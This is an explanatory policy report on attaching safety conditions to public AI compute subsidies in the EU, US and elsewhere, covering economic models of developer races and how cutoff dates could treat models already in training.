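# Safety conditions on public funding for AI compute, and how cutoff dates treat models already in training

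## Compute subsidies, safety conditions and exemptions for existing projects

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. It is expensive and a few companies own most of it, so governments on several continents help others get access through free time on public supercomputers, vouchers, grants, tax relief, land and advance orders for capacity. Governments can attach conditions to this support. Davies and Vipra (2025) interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts for *Computing Commons*, an Ada Lovelace Institute study, and found that funders most often ask recipients to publish their results or use a particular licence. Funders could also set safety conditions, which require safety practices such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release or guarding it against theft.

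Does public compute funding with a safety condition change how developers behave? And what should happen to a model that is already partly trained when the condition takes effect?

### Why training takes so much compute

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (the weights, or parameters) that turn an input such as a sentence into an output such as the likely next word. Training is the search for good values of those numbers. The computer takes a batch of text, predicts each next word, measures the error, works out how a small change in every weight would have reduced it, and makes those changes. Then it takes the next batch. Engineers estimate the total work with a rule of thumb:

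C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, so training it took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. A model ten times as large that learns from ten times as much text needs a hundred times the compute. Developers pay for more compute because results improve fairly predictably as it grows. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) rely heavily on this pattern when they argue, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, that governments should pay attention to chips.

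*Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) puts the capacity of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a US pilot that gives researchers free computing, at 3.77 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. That is equivalent to about 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If all of it were used to train one model at 40 per cent of its theoretical speed, a plausible figure for a large run, it would repeat the GPT-3 run in about two and a half days. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about two years. No publicly known model had reached 10²⁶ when Sastry and colleagues wrote in February 2024, but the largest have almost certainly passed it since. A scheme of NAIRR's size can therefore matter a great deal to a university but hardly at all to a leading AI company, which limits its use as a way to influence leading companies.

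Chips are physical, so a provider can count the hours a user consumes and cut off access, which helps a funder who wants to set terms. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy, so a funder who has paid for those has much less to withhold afterwards.

### The stages of a training run

Developers first choose the model's architecture, its training data and how long to train it. They then pre-train it on large amounts of data, a long stage that takes months on one cluster of chips for the biggest models. At intervals they save the model's weights as a checkpoint, so that training can resume from there after a fault. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour and skills through fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Finally, developers deploy the model, and it answers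 users' requests (inference).

Sastry and colleagues wrote that enhancing a model after pre-training typically needs much less compute than pre-training itself. That was a fair description in early 2024, but it is out of date as a general rule because developers now use large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning. They also build several releases on one pre-trained model. A training run's end is therefore harder to identify than its beginning, which is fairly clear, and this matters when a law or contract has to define which runs are exempt.

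### What public support looks like

Free machine time is the oldest form of compute subsidy. EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing programme, gives researchers free time on its machines, and companies can also get it if they commit to publishing their results (Nagar and Eaves).

Vouchers and usage subsidies use public money to pay for compute from private providers. Under the IndiaAI mission, approved users, mostly researchers, non-profits and government bodies, choose the chips or cloud service they need and apply for a subsidy towards the cost. Davies and Vipra warn that such schemes can subsidise the companies that already dominate the market, and that they leave public bodies with less control over what users do.

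Grants, loans and tax relief lower the cost of building data centres. President Trump's Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), told the Secretary of Commerce to launch an initiative to provide financial support for large data-centre projects, which could include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements. Grants are much larger one step up the supply chain, where the US and the EU have each provided about $50 billion for chip factories, according to Sastry and colleagues.

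Public land is a newer form of subsidy. In July 2026 the Department of Energy chose the investment firm Brookfield to develop and operate a 1.8-gigawatt AI campus on part of the department's Paducah site in Kentucky (*Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access*, 2026). Private investors are to provide more than $100 billion, and the government provides the site, with its existing power lines, water and fibre. The announcement covers electricity prices and jobs at length but includes nothing on the safety of the models. A similar plan for the Savannah River site in South Carolina still depends on "safety and security reviews", according to MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project*, but those reviews are listed with the site's permits, and there is no sign that they extend to AI models.

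The EU chose advance purchase to support its AI Gigafactories, up to seven very large computing sites for which it opened a tender in July 2026. EU law also allowed a contribution to construction costs, but the tender instead offers a promise to buy machine time later. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), the EU's purchases can equal up to 17 per cent of the cost of a site's computing infrastructure, and participating states must at least match them. The operator raises the money and builds the site, and can show lenders that it has a guaranteed customer. The Brussels Times, in *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*, reports public backing of up to €10 billion, but only about €1 billion of that is a firm EU commitment, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for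 AI Gigafactories* (2026). The larger sites are to hold at least 100,000 AI chips each. At H100 speeds and the same 40 per cent utilisation, one of them could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in under six weeks, so the support is large enough that a leading developer might want it. Nobody has won a contract yet, and EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gives deadlines in December 2026 and February 2027.

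Who signs the contract with the government depends on the form of support. A researcher who receives free machine time also trains the model. At Paducah or in a Gigafactory, the government contracts with whoever builds and runs the data centre, and the AI developer may be that company's customer. In that case, a safety condition applies to the developer only if the operator has to pass it on.

### Rules, conditions and selection criteria

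A government that wants a safety practice adopted can require it of everyone, require it of those who take public support, or favour applicants who offer it. People often call all three "requirements", but they work differently.

A rule binds everyone in its scope. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required any American company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to notify the government and share the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. This applied whether or not the company had ever received a subsidy, so it could not avoid the requirement by turning down a grant.

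A safety condition on a compute subsidy binds only the developers who accept the subsidy. They will accept only if it is worth more to them than the burden of complying, which economists call the participation constraint. This constraint is hardest to meet for the richest developers, where safety matters most, because they have the least need for public help.

A safety criterion for selecting bids gives safer applicants a better chance of being chosen, but it does not oblige any applicant to meet it. It affects the outcome only if there are more bidders than places and safety carries significant weight in the scoring. A bidder's promises at this stage bind it later only if the funder writes them into the contract.

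One American programme included safety in both its selection criteria and its lease conditions. Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), which President Biden signed in his last week in office, offered federal land for data centres able to train frontier models. Safety and security measures were one of sixteen unweighted criteria for choosing winners, along with others such as financing, energy efficiency and labour standards, so a bidder with weak safety plans could in principle have made up for them elsewhere. The lease conditions were firmer. An operator had to follow security standards for everything on the site, including model weights, and sign an agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute for joint research and evaluations of the models there. Even these terms applied only as far as the responsible Secretaries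 judged them consistent with national security or the public interest. They also covered only work at the site, so a company could have trained another model elsewhere without them. Lessees paid fair market value for the land, so what the government offered was a place to build and faster permits.

The conditions were never really tested. President Trump revoked the order in July 2025 through Executive Order 14318, before the government invited bids for Savannah River in September and Paducah in November. The White House objected to the revoked order's diversity and climate requirements in *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The replacement order offers land and money without any conditions on model safety.

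The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU information site, says that AI from the Gigafactories "will follow EU standards" on safety, security and ethics. If those standards are just the law that already binds every developer in the EU, they are not a condition of the funding, and the funding adds no safety beyond what the law already requires.

### Kinds of safety condition, and when a project can meet them

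Safety conditions differ in what they govern and in how late a developer can start to comply. For a project already under way, the second difference usually matters more.

| What the condition governs | What the recipient does | How late compliance can start |
|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | Protects the weights from theft and tampering | Ideally before pre-training; later protection cannot undo a theft |
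| Testing before release | Checks for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Any time before release, though late results leave less room for repair |
| Outside evaluation | Gives an independent body access to the model | During training, on a checkpoint, or after it |
| Incident reporting | Tells the funder or a regulator about failures and misuse | Any date, for incidents from then on |
| Limits on use | Bars some uses or customers | At deployment, unless the weights are already public |

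A developer in the middle of pre-training could take on most of this without stopping the run. Conditions on how the model is made are harder to meet at that stage. If a funder requires developers to remove certain dangerous material from the training data, a developer whose model has already learned from it can comply fully only by starting again. Applicants for land under Executive Order 14141 had to submit a plan for the training work, which likewise makes sense only before the work begins. Whether a condition should apply to existing runs may therefore depend on the condition.

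### Grandfathering and the three choices behind a cutoff

Grandfathering means exempting, permanently or temporarily, whatever existed or had begun before a new rule. Building codes often include such exemptions. Suppose a town requires fire sprinklers in every new house from 1 January. Families in existing houses can carry on without them. It is less clear whether the rule should apply to a builder who, on 31 December, has a permit and a signed contract and has started digging.

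The town has to choose a cutoff date for the exemption, and it need not be the day the rule takes effect. If the town announces the rule in June and exempts everything begun by December, builders have six months to rush to start projects. It could instead exempt only projects begun by the June announcement, which would prevent the rush but apply the rule to people who had no warning.

An exemption for existing projects also has to specify which event counts as the start. This commencement test could be the permit, the contract, the foundations or the finished roof. In AI, the possible events are further apart in time. The Department of Energy asked for offers at Paducah in November 2025, selected the developers by July 2026 and expects construction to end in 2031. If a safety condition were introduced in 2028, the campus would count as an existing project under some tests and a new one under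 others, while the models it will eventually train would not have begun under any of them. The exemption therefore has to specify whether it covers the building, the contract or the model. For a model alone, the starting event could be the reservation of chips, the first day of pre-training, the end of pre-training or the release. The EU's AI Act uses release, temporarily exempting general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025.

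Exemptions can also differ in length. The old houses might be exempt forever, until the owner builds an extension, or for five years to give the owner time to fit sprinklers, which is called a phase-in. Changes like the extension are the difficult case for AI models, because developers keep changing a model after release, and heavy post-training may give it abilities that nobody had tested when the exemption began.

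### What evidence there is

Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of a compute programme with safety conditions, and the American order that came closest to creating one lasted six months. Whether such conditions change behaviour therefore has to be judged from indirect evidence. Economists have modelled when a subsidy makes a developer more careful, but their answers depend on their assumptions about what developers want. The published terms of compute programmes show what funders ask for but give very little evidence of what recipients then do. Court rulings bear on what a funder may lawfully demand. The best records of behaviour over decades come from outside AI, especially from American conservation compliance, under which farmers lose federal benefits if they drain wetlands or farm highly erodible land without an approved plan. Farmland differs from a training run in obvious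 ways, including that inspectors can observe it directly.

Somewhat more evidence is available on training runs already under way. It comes from cutoff dates in pollution control, energy tax credits and research funding, the transition clauses of AI laws, and a few cases in which developers stopped a training run partway through.

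## Economic models of when a subsidy makes developers safer

A developer that receives cheap compute can use it to make its model safer, more capable, or both. Its choice depends partly on its rivals, since a company that spends heavily on safety may lose the market to one that doesn't. Economists study such situations with game theory, which works out what each developer will do given its goals and what the others do. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) presents the model that bears most directly on compute subsidies. The subsidy in that model has no safety condition, so the model is a guide to the effect of cheap compute alone.

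### A race between two developers

Each developer buys compute at a price r per unit and divides it between performance work (Xₚ) and safety work (Xₛ). Performance, p, grows with the compute spent on it:

p = B × Xₚ^β

B is the developer's skill at turning compute into performance, and β is how fast the returns grow. With β = 0.5, four times the compute gives twice the performance. Safety, s, has a similar formula with one addition:

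s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)

A and α play the same roles for safety as B and β do for performance. θ measures how strongly the two goals conflict. If θ = 1, doubling a system's performance halves the safety it gets from the same safety compute. If θ is negative, better performance makes safety easier.

Jensen and colleagues treat s as the odds that a developer does not cause a disaster, so s = 9 means nine to one, or a 90 per cent chance of no disaster. The chance of winning the race, q, is the developer's share of total performance:

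q = p / (p + the rival's p)

A developer with twice its rival's performance therefore wins two times in three. Its expected payoff, u, is

u = σ × q − (1 − σ) × d − r × (Xₛ + Xₚ)

Here σ is the probability that nobody causes a disaster. The winner's prize is worth 1, and the last term is the compute bill. If there is a disaster, the prize is wiped out and the developer loses d. In this version each developer can cause a disaster independently, so σ is the product of the two developers' probabilities of avoiding one. Some of the results change in another version, where only the winner can cause a disaster.

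Jensen and colleagues used a computer to find the Nash equilibrium, the point at which neither developer would gain by changing its spending. They checked their four main claims at many combinations of values but did not prove them.

### Cheaper compute for everyone

When the developers are identical, cheaper compute for both of them lowers safety if θ is greater than α/β and raises it if θ is smaller. This is because multiplying both kinds of compute by a number c greater than one changes a developer's safety odds by a factor of c^(α − θβ). That factor is less than one when θβ is greater than α, meaning the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes.

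Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the tipping point is θ = 1, and each developer starts with odds of nine to one of avoiding a disaster. The chance of a disaster is then 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent. With θ = 2, doubling both kinds of compute cuts each developer's odds to about 6.4 to one. To keep its odds at nine to one, a developer that doubled its performance compute would have to quadruple its safety compute.

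Developers might not keep the same split, though. The last row below shows the split they would choose after the price of compute halves, assuming that a disaster does each of them harm equal to half the value of the prize. All the starting values are invented.

| Chance of a disaster | θ = 0.5 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the price cut | 19% | 19% |
| Both kinds of compute double | 16% | 25% |
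| The price halves and developers choose a new split | 17% | 20% |

With θ = 2, the developers in the last row more than double their safety compute and increase their performance compute by only about half, yet the chance of a disaster rises slightly. Even a clear shift in developers' budgets towards safety is therefore weak evidence that a subsidy is working.

Nobody has a good estimate of θ for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues cite 2022 work in which helpful and harmless language models improved similarly with size, which would be a reason for optimism. But those chatbots are a long way from systems that could cause a disaster, and θ may change as models become more capable.

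### Subsidising one developer

If a government gives the discount to only one developer and makes it large enough, the chance of a disaster in the model falls almost to zero, provided that developers lose something in a disaster. The rival can no longer compete in practice, so the favoured developer stops worrying about the race and spends its discounted compute on safety. But a small discount can make a disaster more likely, unless θ is quite low, because the recipient is still racing. A government that ran out of money before the discount was large enough could therefore leave the risk higher than if it had offered no discount.

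This result depends on the prize having a fixed size. A real AI company earns more from a more capable model even without rivals, so it would still have a reason to put performance first. Jensen and colleagues accept that the claim is then no longer strictly true. The government would also be creating something close to a monopoly, with far more compute than most public programmes have.

With a more modest discount, safety depends on who receives it. In one example, one developer is twice as productive as the other (it has twice the B), and whoever gets the subsidy pays half price. When θ is fairly high, the stronger developer is the better recipient, since a longer lead relieves the pressure on it to sacrifice safety. When θ is low and either developer can cause a disaster, it is better to help the weaker one, because both are willing to invest in safety and a wider gap would push the weaker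 one to sacrifice safety to keep up. If only the winner can cause a disaster, the stronger developer is the better choice whenever θ is above −1. At the highest values of θ in the example, however, subsidising neither is safest.

An alternative is to fund the developer that cares most about safety. Jensen and colleagues represent how much a developer cares as a belief about A. A careful developer thinks safety is expensive to achieve, while a careless one thinks it is cheap and so does too little. Subsidising the careful developer is better if the two disagree enough and only the winner can cause a disaster, but it can be worse than subsidising the careless one if they disagree only a little.

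The reason is clearest when the developers differ in how much they would lose from a disaster. Subsidising the careful developer puts its careless rival further behind, and the rival drops safety work to catch up. The careful developer may not be able to make up for that. If the careless developer gets the subsidy instead, it is under less pressure and can do some safety work, while the careful one won't sacrifice much safety to keep up. In one example where the careful developer would lose twice as much from a disaster, subsidising the careless one gives a safer result at every value of θ tested. This reasoning doesn't apply to a developer that cares only about safety, but few frontier companies fit that description.

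### Paying for safety instead of compute

So far the recipient could do what it liked with the compute. *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, Jensen's summary of a follow-up with the same two colleagues, compares three stricter arrangements:

- a discount on compute for safety research only
- a discount on all compute, for developers that an auditor certifies will reach a set level of safety
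- a penalty for developers that fail to reach that level, with no discount for anyone

Roughly speaking, all three do better than an unconditional discount. Certified subsidies and penalties can also be much more effective than a safety-only discount, in both safety and cost. Jensen offers the full paper on request, but it does not seem to have been published, so this ranking deserves less weight than the 2023 results.

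Certification has to be based on how safe the developer will be after it receives the subsidy. A laboratory with odds of nine to one passes today if the funder requires eight to one. With θ = 2, if it then uses the subsidy to double both kinds of compute, its odds fall to 6.4 to one, which is below the threshold. An auditor who looked at the plan for the subsidised compute would refuse to certify the laboratory. To double its performance compute and still meet the threshold, the laboratory would have to roughly triple its safety compute.

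Offering the subsidy to any company that will meet the threshold also gives a reckless rival a reason to become more careful. If the funder instead picks one careful company, its competitors can only respond by racing harder. The auditor in the follow-up examines spending plans, which can change, so a real funder would need to check again later and be able to stop or recover the support.

Auditors also need incentives to be honest. *Both eyes open* (2023) models a market in which private regulators check AI companies, and compares two ways for a government to pay the regulators. One is a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, which pays nothing when all the companies are safe. The other is an advance payment that the government takes back if the regulator misses an unsafe company. The advance payment rewards a regulator whose companies behave well, but it works only if another body also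 monitors the companies.

A funder can't use penalties in the same way. Under a grant contract, it can normally only demand its support back, which is a weak threat if the support was small relative to the company's resources.

### Rewarding careful developers or slowing careless ones

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares rewards and punishments in a different kind of race. Over many rounds, developers either take precautions, which cost money and slow them down, or skip them. They copy whichever strategy is doing better. A developer that skips precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

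If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the outcome depends on the risk of disaster. When the risk is above about 78 per cent, developers choose safety without encouragement. Between 33 and 78 per cent, they would all be better off if everyone were careful, but they drift towards carelessness. Below 33 per cent, developers do best, even as a group, by being careless.

Jensen and colleagues model developers that reward and punish each other, although they describe the work as a study of government taxes and subsidies. A careful developer can slow a careless rival, for instance by reporting its misconduct, or speed up another careful developer by sharing staff and knowledge. Either action slows the developer that takes it. A government pays in money and isn't in the race, so the model is only a loose analogy for government incentives.

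In the middle range, where developers need an incentive to act safely, punishment generally works at least as well as reward, except when the reward slows the giver a lot but speeds up the recipient much more. In the low-risk range, strong punishment can hold back development that would have benefited the developers, which rewards don't do. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when the size of the risk is unknown, and that punishment may be stronger when the risk is clearly high.

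That conclusion somewhat overstates the case for rewards in public policy, because the model counts only the developers' gains and losses and leaves out any harm a disaster does to others. If the public would also suffer, carelessness is acceptable in fewer cases, and there is less reason to worry about restraining it.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds a similar trade-off for companies that build products on another firm's model. Audits and fines increase investment in safety but reduce profits, which might slow adoption. Subsidies increase both safety investment and profits, but the government has to fund them.

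### Which developers would accept the offer

These results matter only if developers take the subsidy. A simple form of the participation constraint is

V ≥ F + m × T

V is the value of the support to the developer. F is the direct cost of complying, such as staff and testing, m is the profit the developer loses for each month of delay, and T is the number of months of delay the condition causes. Only costs that the developer would not have borne anyway count.

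Here is the inequality for two developers, with invented figures in millions of dollars.

| | Small laboratory | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the support (V) | 5 | 50 |
| Direct cost of complying (F) | 0.5 | 10 |
| Profit lost per month of delay (m) | 0.2 | 300 |
| Delay (T) | 2 months | half a month |
| Total cost | 0.9 | 160 |
| Decision | Accepts | Declines |

The frontier developer turns down ten times as much support because of a two-week delay, though it would accept a delay of up to about four days. If it could do the required tests without pausing training, the condition would cost it $10 million and it would accept. A funder that wants large companies to take part should therefore consider the timing of its conditions at least as carefully as the size of its grants.

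V is the subsidy's value to the recipient, which can differ from what the government spends. A laboratory that can't raise money may value free compute at more than the market price. A company with its own data centres may value it at less, especially if it would have to adapt its software to different chips. Shortages raise the value even for rich companies. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has told investors that demand for compute has historically exceeded supply.

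Much of the cost of a delay comes from competitors who are not delayed. If the other leading companies accepted the same condition, the frontier developer might lose only $60 million a month. Its total cost would then be $40 million, and it would accept. *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation* similarly argues that developers may prefer to be bound by penalties if their rivals are too. A voluntary subsidy can't guarantee that rivals will be bound, since any company can decline it and continue without delay, much as some American farmers have given up farm payments to avoid the conditions.

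A developer may also accept the subsidy because it already does everything the condition requires. The condition then costs nothing to meet and has no effect on safety. It changes behaviour only if meeting it costs the developer something, but no more than the subsidy is worth.

### Measuring safety, and who is in the race

The economic model assumes that everyone knows each developer's odds of avoiding a disaster. In practice, evaluators can test whether an AI model helps with particular dangerous tasks or misbehaves in particular situations, but nobody can turn the results into reliable odds of a disaster. Funders would have to certify something easier to observe, such as test results or security measures. A developer could then improve on those measures without becoming much safer, which would shrink the advantage of certified subsidies over other kinds by an unknown amount.

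Jensen and colleagues also keep the number of developers fixed, and they warn that their model is a poor guide to cases where some would enter or leave. Entry is a real possibility, because many public compute programmes exist to help newcomers. If each developer has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, going from two developers to three raises the overall risk from 19 to 27 per cent, even if none becomes less careful. A university group with a small allocation isn't a third competitor at the frontier, so this concern applies mainly to very large subsidies. Companies leaving the race could make it safer, unless they moved to a country with weaker rules.

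### Checking what earmarked compute is for

A safety-only discount requires the funder to distinguish safety research from other research. A cloud provider can often see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but both kinds of research involve training and running models. An experiment that makes a model follow instructions more reliably might count as safety work, but would probably also improve the product.

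The best public figures on safety's share of research compute come from Anthropic. In *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, Soni (2026) reported for Reuters that the company estimated the share at about 6 per cent in a sample week in July 2026, and at 12 per cent for research done by AI. When work served safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, so the estimate is conservative. A subsidy for safety compute would give a company a reason to count such work as safety. If another 10 per cent of its research compute served both purposes equally, a company with Anthropic's 6 per cent could report 16 per cent instead without changing its experiments.

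Gan points out that Anthropic's estimate relies on "best-effort labels for one week", and that the company plans its compute as a whole rather than by individual workload. A funder could hardly audit spending by workload, because the company doesn't yet keep those accounts. Outside checks may improve this. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and data to monitor such figures.

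Gan's own model assumes a regulator that decides how one company divides its compute and can observe and enforce the split. The main scenario lasts 18 months and starts from an assumed 75 per cent chance of losing control of AI. Raising the safety share from 5 to nearly 15 per cent, by taking compute from customers, lowers that chance to 58 per cent. Doing more of the safety work early lowers it to about 51 per cent, because knowledge gained early protects everything that follows. These numbers illustrate the model's assumptions and are not forecasts, but the point about timing is plausible and counts against safety conditions that take effect late in a project.

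Gan also tests what happens when the regulator has to commit to a fixed split before knowing how safety research works. The result depends most on whether safety work advances capability, which is also the hardest distinction to audit. If it doesn't, not knowing the rest adds at most 0.28 percentage points of risk compared with the best fixed split. If it does, the added risk is as much as 5.9 points in the main case, since a better-informed regulator would have known that it could allocate more to safety work.

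Even with perfect labels, a subsidy restricted to safety may not increase total safety work. Suppose a company uses 60 units of its own compute for safety and receives 50 more that it may use only for safety. It can move 50 units of its existing safety work to the public machines and use the compute this frees for capability research. An auditor would find that the company had used all the subsidised compute correctly, but total safety work would still be 60 units and capability research would have gained 50.

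A funder could require the company to keep up its own safety spending, but the funder would then have to audit all of the company's compute, not just the part it paid for. Giving the compute to independent safety researchers who have no capability programme to divert it to would be easier. They would still need access to the leading companies' models, which a grant of compute doesn't provide.

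## What public compute programmes require, and how much recipients need them

Public funders have not tried most of the arrangements in those models. Their terms deal at length with who owns a data centre, where its data is kept and who may use it, but rarely cover how a developer should test or guard an AI model.

### Free time on European supercomputers

The EU's AI Factories give companies and researchers free time on AI-optimised supercomputers, along with technical support. There are 19 in 16 countries, and EuroHPC JU puts the investment at €2.6 billion. In return, users generally promise EuroHPC JU that they will acknowledge the machines in their publications, contribute to dissemination events and submit a report when their allocation ends. These general commitments don't cover a model's capabilities or its protection from theft, though individual calls can add terms.

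For the smallest allocations, EuroHPC JU checks eligibility and technical fit within two working days. Its *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* offers small companies up to 50,000 hours on GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, over at most three months, with approval in four working days. Neither period is long enough to assess a training plan for dangerous abilities, and for most of these projects an assessment would be a waste of effort. On H100s running at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, 50,000 hours provide about a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would need 70 to 90 million hours.

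Small compute allocations can still enable harm. Stripping the safeguards from a model with public weights can take only a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it, so a funder that looked only at the size of an allocation would miss this risk. Banning such work in the terms of use would not burden honest applicants.

Testing requirements would fit larger projects better. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* has a separate route for anyone who needs more than 50,000 GPU hours, for up to a year, and these applications are evaluated after a cutoff date. A funder could require tests or a security plan on this route only.

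### What a Gigafactory's operator must do

The planned AI Gigafactories matter more for safety, since a full-size one could train a frontier model. The *Tender Specifications* (2026) from EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing body, set out many duties for the operator, most of which concern European control, or "sovereignty". An EU-controlled company must lead the project. The site must be in the EU, qualified staff must run its core systems from within the EU, and its operational data must stay there. EuroHPC JU also expects the site to run on European-controlled software within four years of opening.

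Some of the wording that sounds like a safety condition covers only information security. EuroHPC JU wants each site to be a facility of "secure and trustworthy AI", but the trustworthiness measures it asks bidders to describe are an information security management system, encryption, secure environments for sensitive work and a plan for quantum-resistant encryption. These measures would usefully help protect any model weights stored at the site, but they don't address the risk from a model that is dangerous in its owner's hands.

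User screening comes closer to a safety condition. The operator must screen every request for access, and a Public Governance Body must approve in advance any agreement with a non-EU entity that might raise concerns about the Union's strategic interests, autonomy or security. The body also monitors who uses the site and can suggest further measures. Screening covers all the capacity, including whatever a hyperscaler (a very large cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft) rents and resells. The EU could therefore turn away a developer on safety grounds if it added the risks of the developer's model to the reasons for concern.

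Security carries modest weight in the scoring of bids. It shares a category with user support, trustworthiness and screening, worth 15 of the 100 technical points. The technical score makes up 40 per cent of the overall quality score, so the whole category contributes at most 6 points in 100, while European autonomy and added value contribute up to 12. But a bid that scores fewer than 9 of the 15 points fails outright, which is a firmer requirement than the unweighted criteria in President Biden's order on federal land.

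### What developers at the site must do

The developers who would train models at a Gigafactory have far fewer duties. The project has to comply with the AI Act and the EU's data protection law, but both already apply to developers in the EU. Large commercial customers can run their share of the machines with considerable autonomy. EuroHPC JU exempts their services from the general sovereignty conditions, but not from user screening. Neither the minimum requirements nor the award criteria for technical quality and impact call for tests of dangerous abilities or outside evaluations of models.

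The specifications include "AI guardrails for safety and compliance" and auditing tools in a catalogue of services that the operator offers, mainly to public administrations and small companies. A developer that brings its own model and software has no stated duty to use these guardrails or tools.

Governments could require more of recipients in return for the machine time they buy. EuroHPC JU explained before the call that each participating state will manage and allocate its own share. A state that wanted safety testing could therefore write it into its access rules without renegotiating with the operator. But another state might require nothing, and developers could apply there instead.

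The public share of the compute is large enough to matter to a developer without much money. For each of the larger sites, the EU has set aside €200 million for the first phase, and the participating states must at least match it. At an assumed price of €2 per H100-hour, €400 million buys 200 million hours over five years, enough for two or three training runs of 10²⁶ operations. The operators will set the real prices in their bids, and these may be higher because they include support and software. Two hundred million hours is equal to about 4,600 chips running around the clock for five years, but a site must open with at least the equivalent of 40,000 H100s, so access rules of this kind would leave about eight-ninths of its capacity uncovered.

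The EU has firmly committed €1 billion, which covers only the first phase. About €4 billion more depends on its next long-term budget, and second-phase payments also depend on whether the operator has met its obligations. The EU could therefore add a safety condition to the later contracts, when it would have about four times as much to offer, if procurement law allows new terms at that stage. But by then, operators may have signed long agreements with customers who did not expect such a condition.

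### Terms in other countries

The task force that designed NAIRR, the US national pool of free research computing, wanted stronger ethical terms than most funders set. Its final report, in January 2023, recommended an ethics advisory board, criteria for judging proposals on privacy and civil rights, and regular training for users. A developer could satisfy all of these without checking whether its model helps people make weapons. The pilot began a year later, and one of its early research themes was safe, secure and trustworthy AI. That theme steers compute towards safety research but doesn't change how other projects treat their models.

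UK Research and Innovation runs access calls for the AI Research Resource, the British equivalent. Under policies it wrote for all research, it expects the researchers it funds to manage ethical risks and check their foreign partners. These policies can catch a careless project, but they leave much to universities' judgement, and few universities have experience testing frontier models.

India, Canada and Japan share the cost of compute with recipients. India's subsidy covers up to 40 per cent. Canada's AI Compute Access Fund supports small and medium-sized companies and pays a larger share if they use Canadian data centres, which favours domestic suppliers. In Japan, the economy ministry's GENIAC programme helps developers of foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many tasks) pay for compute and encourages them to share what they learn.

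| Programme | Support | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC AI Factories | Free machine time | Acknowledgement, dissemination and a final report; calls can add others |
| AI Gigafactories, operator | Advance purchase of machine time | European control, data location, information security, user screening |
| AI Gigafactories, commercial customers | Access to a publicly backed site | User screening and existing EU law |
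| NAIRR pilot, US | Free machine time and other resources | Mainly for open research; safe and trustworthy AI was an early theme |
| AI Research Resource, UK | Free machine time | General research policies on ethics and foreign partners |
| IndiaAI | Up to 40 per cent of compute costs | Approved users and projects |
| AI Compute Access Fund, Canada | Part of compute costs | Small and medium-sized companies; more support for Canadian compute |
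| GENIAC, Japan | Part of compute costs | Selected model developers; sharing of lessons |
| Executive Order 14141, US (revoked) | Federal land and faster permits | Security for model weights; joint research and evaluations with a government institute |

### Federal land in the United States

Biden's Executive Order 14141 is the only entry in the table with terms written for frontier models. It gave the Departments of Defense and Energy until the end of February 2025 to find at least three sites each, and until the end of June to choose developers. Construction was to begin by January 2026, and the sites were to reach full capacity by the end of 2027. A company short of land and power might well have accepted security standards and government evaluations to build that quickly.

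President Trump kept the idea of using federal sites but dropped the safety terms. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah and Savannah River. The replacement order, issued that month, speeds up permits for several kinds of project. A project can qualify by adding more than 100 megawatts of electrical load or by having a sponsor that commits at least $500 million, whatever the developer plans to train.

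Trump could remove all the safety terms by revoking the order because no developer had signed a lease. If the departments had signed leases by the summer of 2025, the terms would have been in contracts, and the new administration would have had to waive or renegotiate them one by one. A funder who wants a condition to stay in force after an election therefore has good reason to put it in contracts early.

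### Proposals for stronger conditions

Sastry and colleagues want governments to oversee how people use subsidised compute. They argue that cheaper access helps careless and malicious users along with everyone else, and that a government paying for the compute shares responsibility for the result. Such oversight suits free compute well because the funder already has the user's name and usage records.

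Tim Fist and Arnab Datta propose a more ambitious exchange in *How to Build the Future of AI in the United States* (2024), written for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. In "special compute zones", the government would make it easier to build very large data centres and expect strong security in return. Fist and Datta worry that a foreign state could steal the weights of a leading model. A company bears only part of the harm from such a theft, so it will probably spend too little on preventing one. The government has leverage because it controls permits that the company can't get elsewhere.

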